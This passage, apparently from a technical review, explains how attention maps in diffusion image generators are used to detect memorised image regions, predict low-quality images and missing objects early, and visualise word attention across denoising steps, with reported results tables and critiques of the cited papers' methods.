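Sometimes only part of an image is a copy, such as a product in front of a new background. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in memorised images, the end token's map at the last denoising step is bright over the copied region. In ordinary images, the map is nearly black, with a few thin edges or scattered points.

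They used the map to improve an existing detector, which relies on the fact that memorised prompts change the model's noise prediction unusually strongly. The new score is

LD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖(ε̂(xₜ, prompt) − ε̂(xₜ, empty prompt)) ∘ m‖ / mean(m)

T is the number of steps, ε̂ is the predicted noise, and m is the end token's map. The symbol ∘ means multiplying the difference at each location by the map's value there, which gives the copied region more weight.

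The table shows the percentage of copies the detector caught in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when it wrongly flagged 1% of other images.

| Steps used | Partial copies, without the map | Partial copies, with the map | Whole copies, without the map | Whole copies, with the map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 56.0 | 92.6 | 100 | 100 |

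The map helps detect partial copies but makes almost no difference for whole ones. The big improvement at 50 steps is partly due to the old detector doing badly in that setting. At ten steps, where the old detector does best, the gain is about three points.

An auditor can't use the one-step result as an early warning, because the map comes from the last step, when the image is already finished. Chen and colleagues show the maps next to copied images but don't score the maps against outlines of the copied parts, so it isn't clear how precisely they locate those parts.

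An auditor can use the bright map to look for copies, but it doesn't show that the end token causes the copying. Kim and No found that removing only that token leaves a memorised image almost unchanged. The signal may also disappear in a generator that handles padding differently, so an auditor would need to check it again on each model.

### Predicting a poor image

Stopping a bad image early saves computation. *Diffusion Probe* trains a small network to predict the finished image's ImageReward score, an automatic estimate of how much people would like the image and how well it fits the prompt. The network's input is the words' attention maps from one early step. It was trained on 15,000 captions and tested on another 5,000.

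At step 5 of 25, the AUROC for telling images with above-median scores from the rest was 0.86 for SDXL, 0.88 for FLUX and 0.84 for Qwen-Image. At the first step, it was 0.53 for SDXL, which is close to chance. For FLUX, it rose to 0.91 by step 10.

Suppose a user wants the best of ten images from one prompt. Generating all ten takes 147 seconds, while running each for five steps and finishing only the most promising one takes 43. Compared with picking an image at random, this raised the average ImageReward from 0.71 to 0.82 for SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for FLUX. The paper doesn't report the score of the true best of ten, so it is unclear how much quality the user loses by not finishing all ten.

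The small gain for FLUX suggests another problem with the AUROC. The test mixes easy and difficult prompts, so a network could score well partly by recognizing the difficult ones. Choosing among ten images from the same prompt is harder.

*Diffusion Probe* is unusual in using maps for more than nouns. When the network used only certain parts of speech, such as nouns and adjectives, its accuracy fell by about 10%. The other words' maps may therefore contain some information about quality, but the paper doesn't give results for each part of speech. It also shows diffuse maps for adjectives whose property is missing from the image. When too few objects appear, the map for the number or object word tends to collapse onto one region.

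### Predicting a missing object

A good image can still lack an object that the prompt requested. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) predict whether each requested object will appear. When the prompt named four objects, Stable Diffusion 2 drew all four in only 31% of images. Yet for 80% of these prompts, at least one of 11 starting noises gave a complete image, so restarting with a different noise is often worthwhile.

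The HEaD+ system pauses generation at a chosen step and gives a network three inputs for each object: its attention map, its text vector from CLIP, and a preview of the finished image calculated from the current latent. If the network predicts that any object will be missing, the generator starts again from new noise. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Step (of 50) | Missing objects caught | Present objects recognised | Simulated time saved |
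| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50.2 | 90.2 | 37.7 |
| 16 | 64.4 | 93.6 | 30.0 |
| 25 | 77.0 | 93.4 | 14.2 |

Checking early saves the most time even though it misses half of the missing objects, because a failed attempt costs so little.

The savings come from a simulation whose published code makes two questionable assumptions. It treats every object in a failed image as missing, which makes failures too easy to catch. It also counts the full generation time for each good image that the system stops early, which overstates the time those mistakes waste. With both corrected, the saving at step 5 for a prompt with four objects is about 23% if each failed image lacks one object and about 38% if it lacks two.

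The attention maps add little to these predictions. At step 25, the network detected 74.8% of missing objects without the maps and 77.0% with them. Without the preview, it detected 62.4%. The preview shows the emerging picture, so an auditor who can compute it may not need the maps.

HEaD+ works only with concrete nouns. Betti and colleagues use a language model to pick out the objects, and they instructed it to skip abstract things and adjectives. They also added a check for relations such as "left" and "above", but it compares the predicted positions of the two objects and doesn't use the relation word's map.

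### Following a word through the steps

An auditor may also want to see when in the denoising process a particular image went wrong. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (July 2026) describes an interactive tool that shows DAAM maps at each of 30 denoising steps. A timeline shows how spread out a word's map is and how much it changes between steps. For two words with maps A and B, the tool shows their overlap, min(A, B), and their difference, A − B, so a user can see which word's map is stronger at each location.

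The tool covers 60 prepared prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with 16 starting noises. The prompts include single objects, objects with an adjective, objects against a background and pairs of objects. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" stays on the fruit, while the map for "table" spreads across the surface. Users can't enter their own prompts, so the tool is currently better suited to learning how the maps behave than to auditing a new case.

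In a pilot study, eight people with relevant technical backgrounds generally rated the tool useful, and most correctly identified the four phases marked on the timeline. But the tool always divides image generation into four phases, so this result shows that people could read the display, not that the model works in four phases. The paper warns that users may mistake the maps for proof of what caused the image, so the study's instructions described the maps only as summaries of attention.
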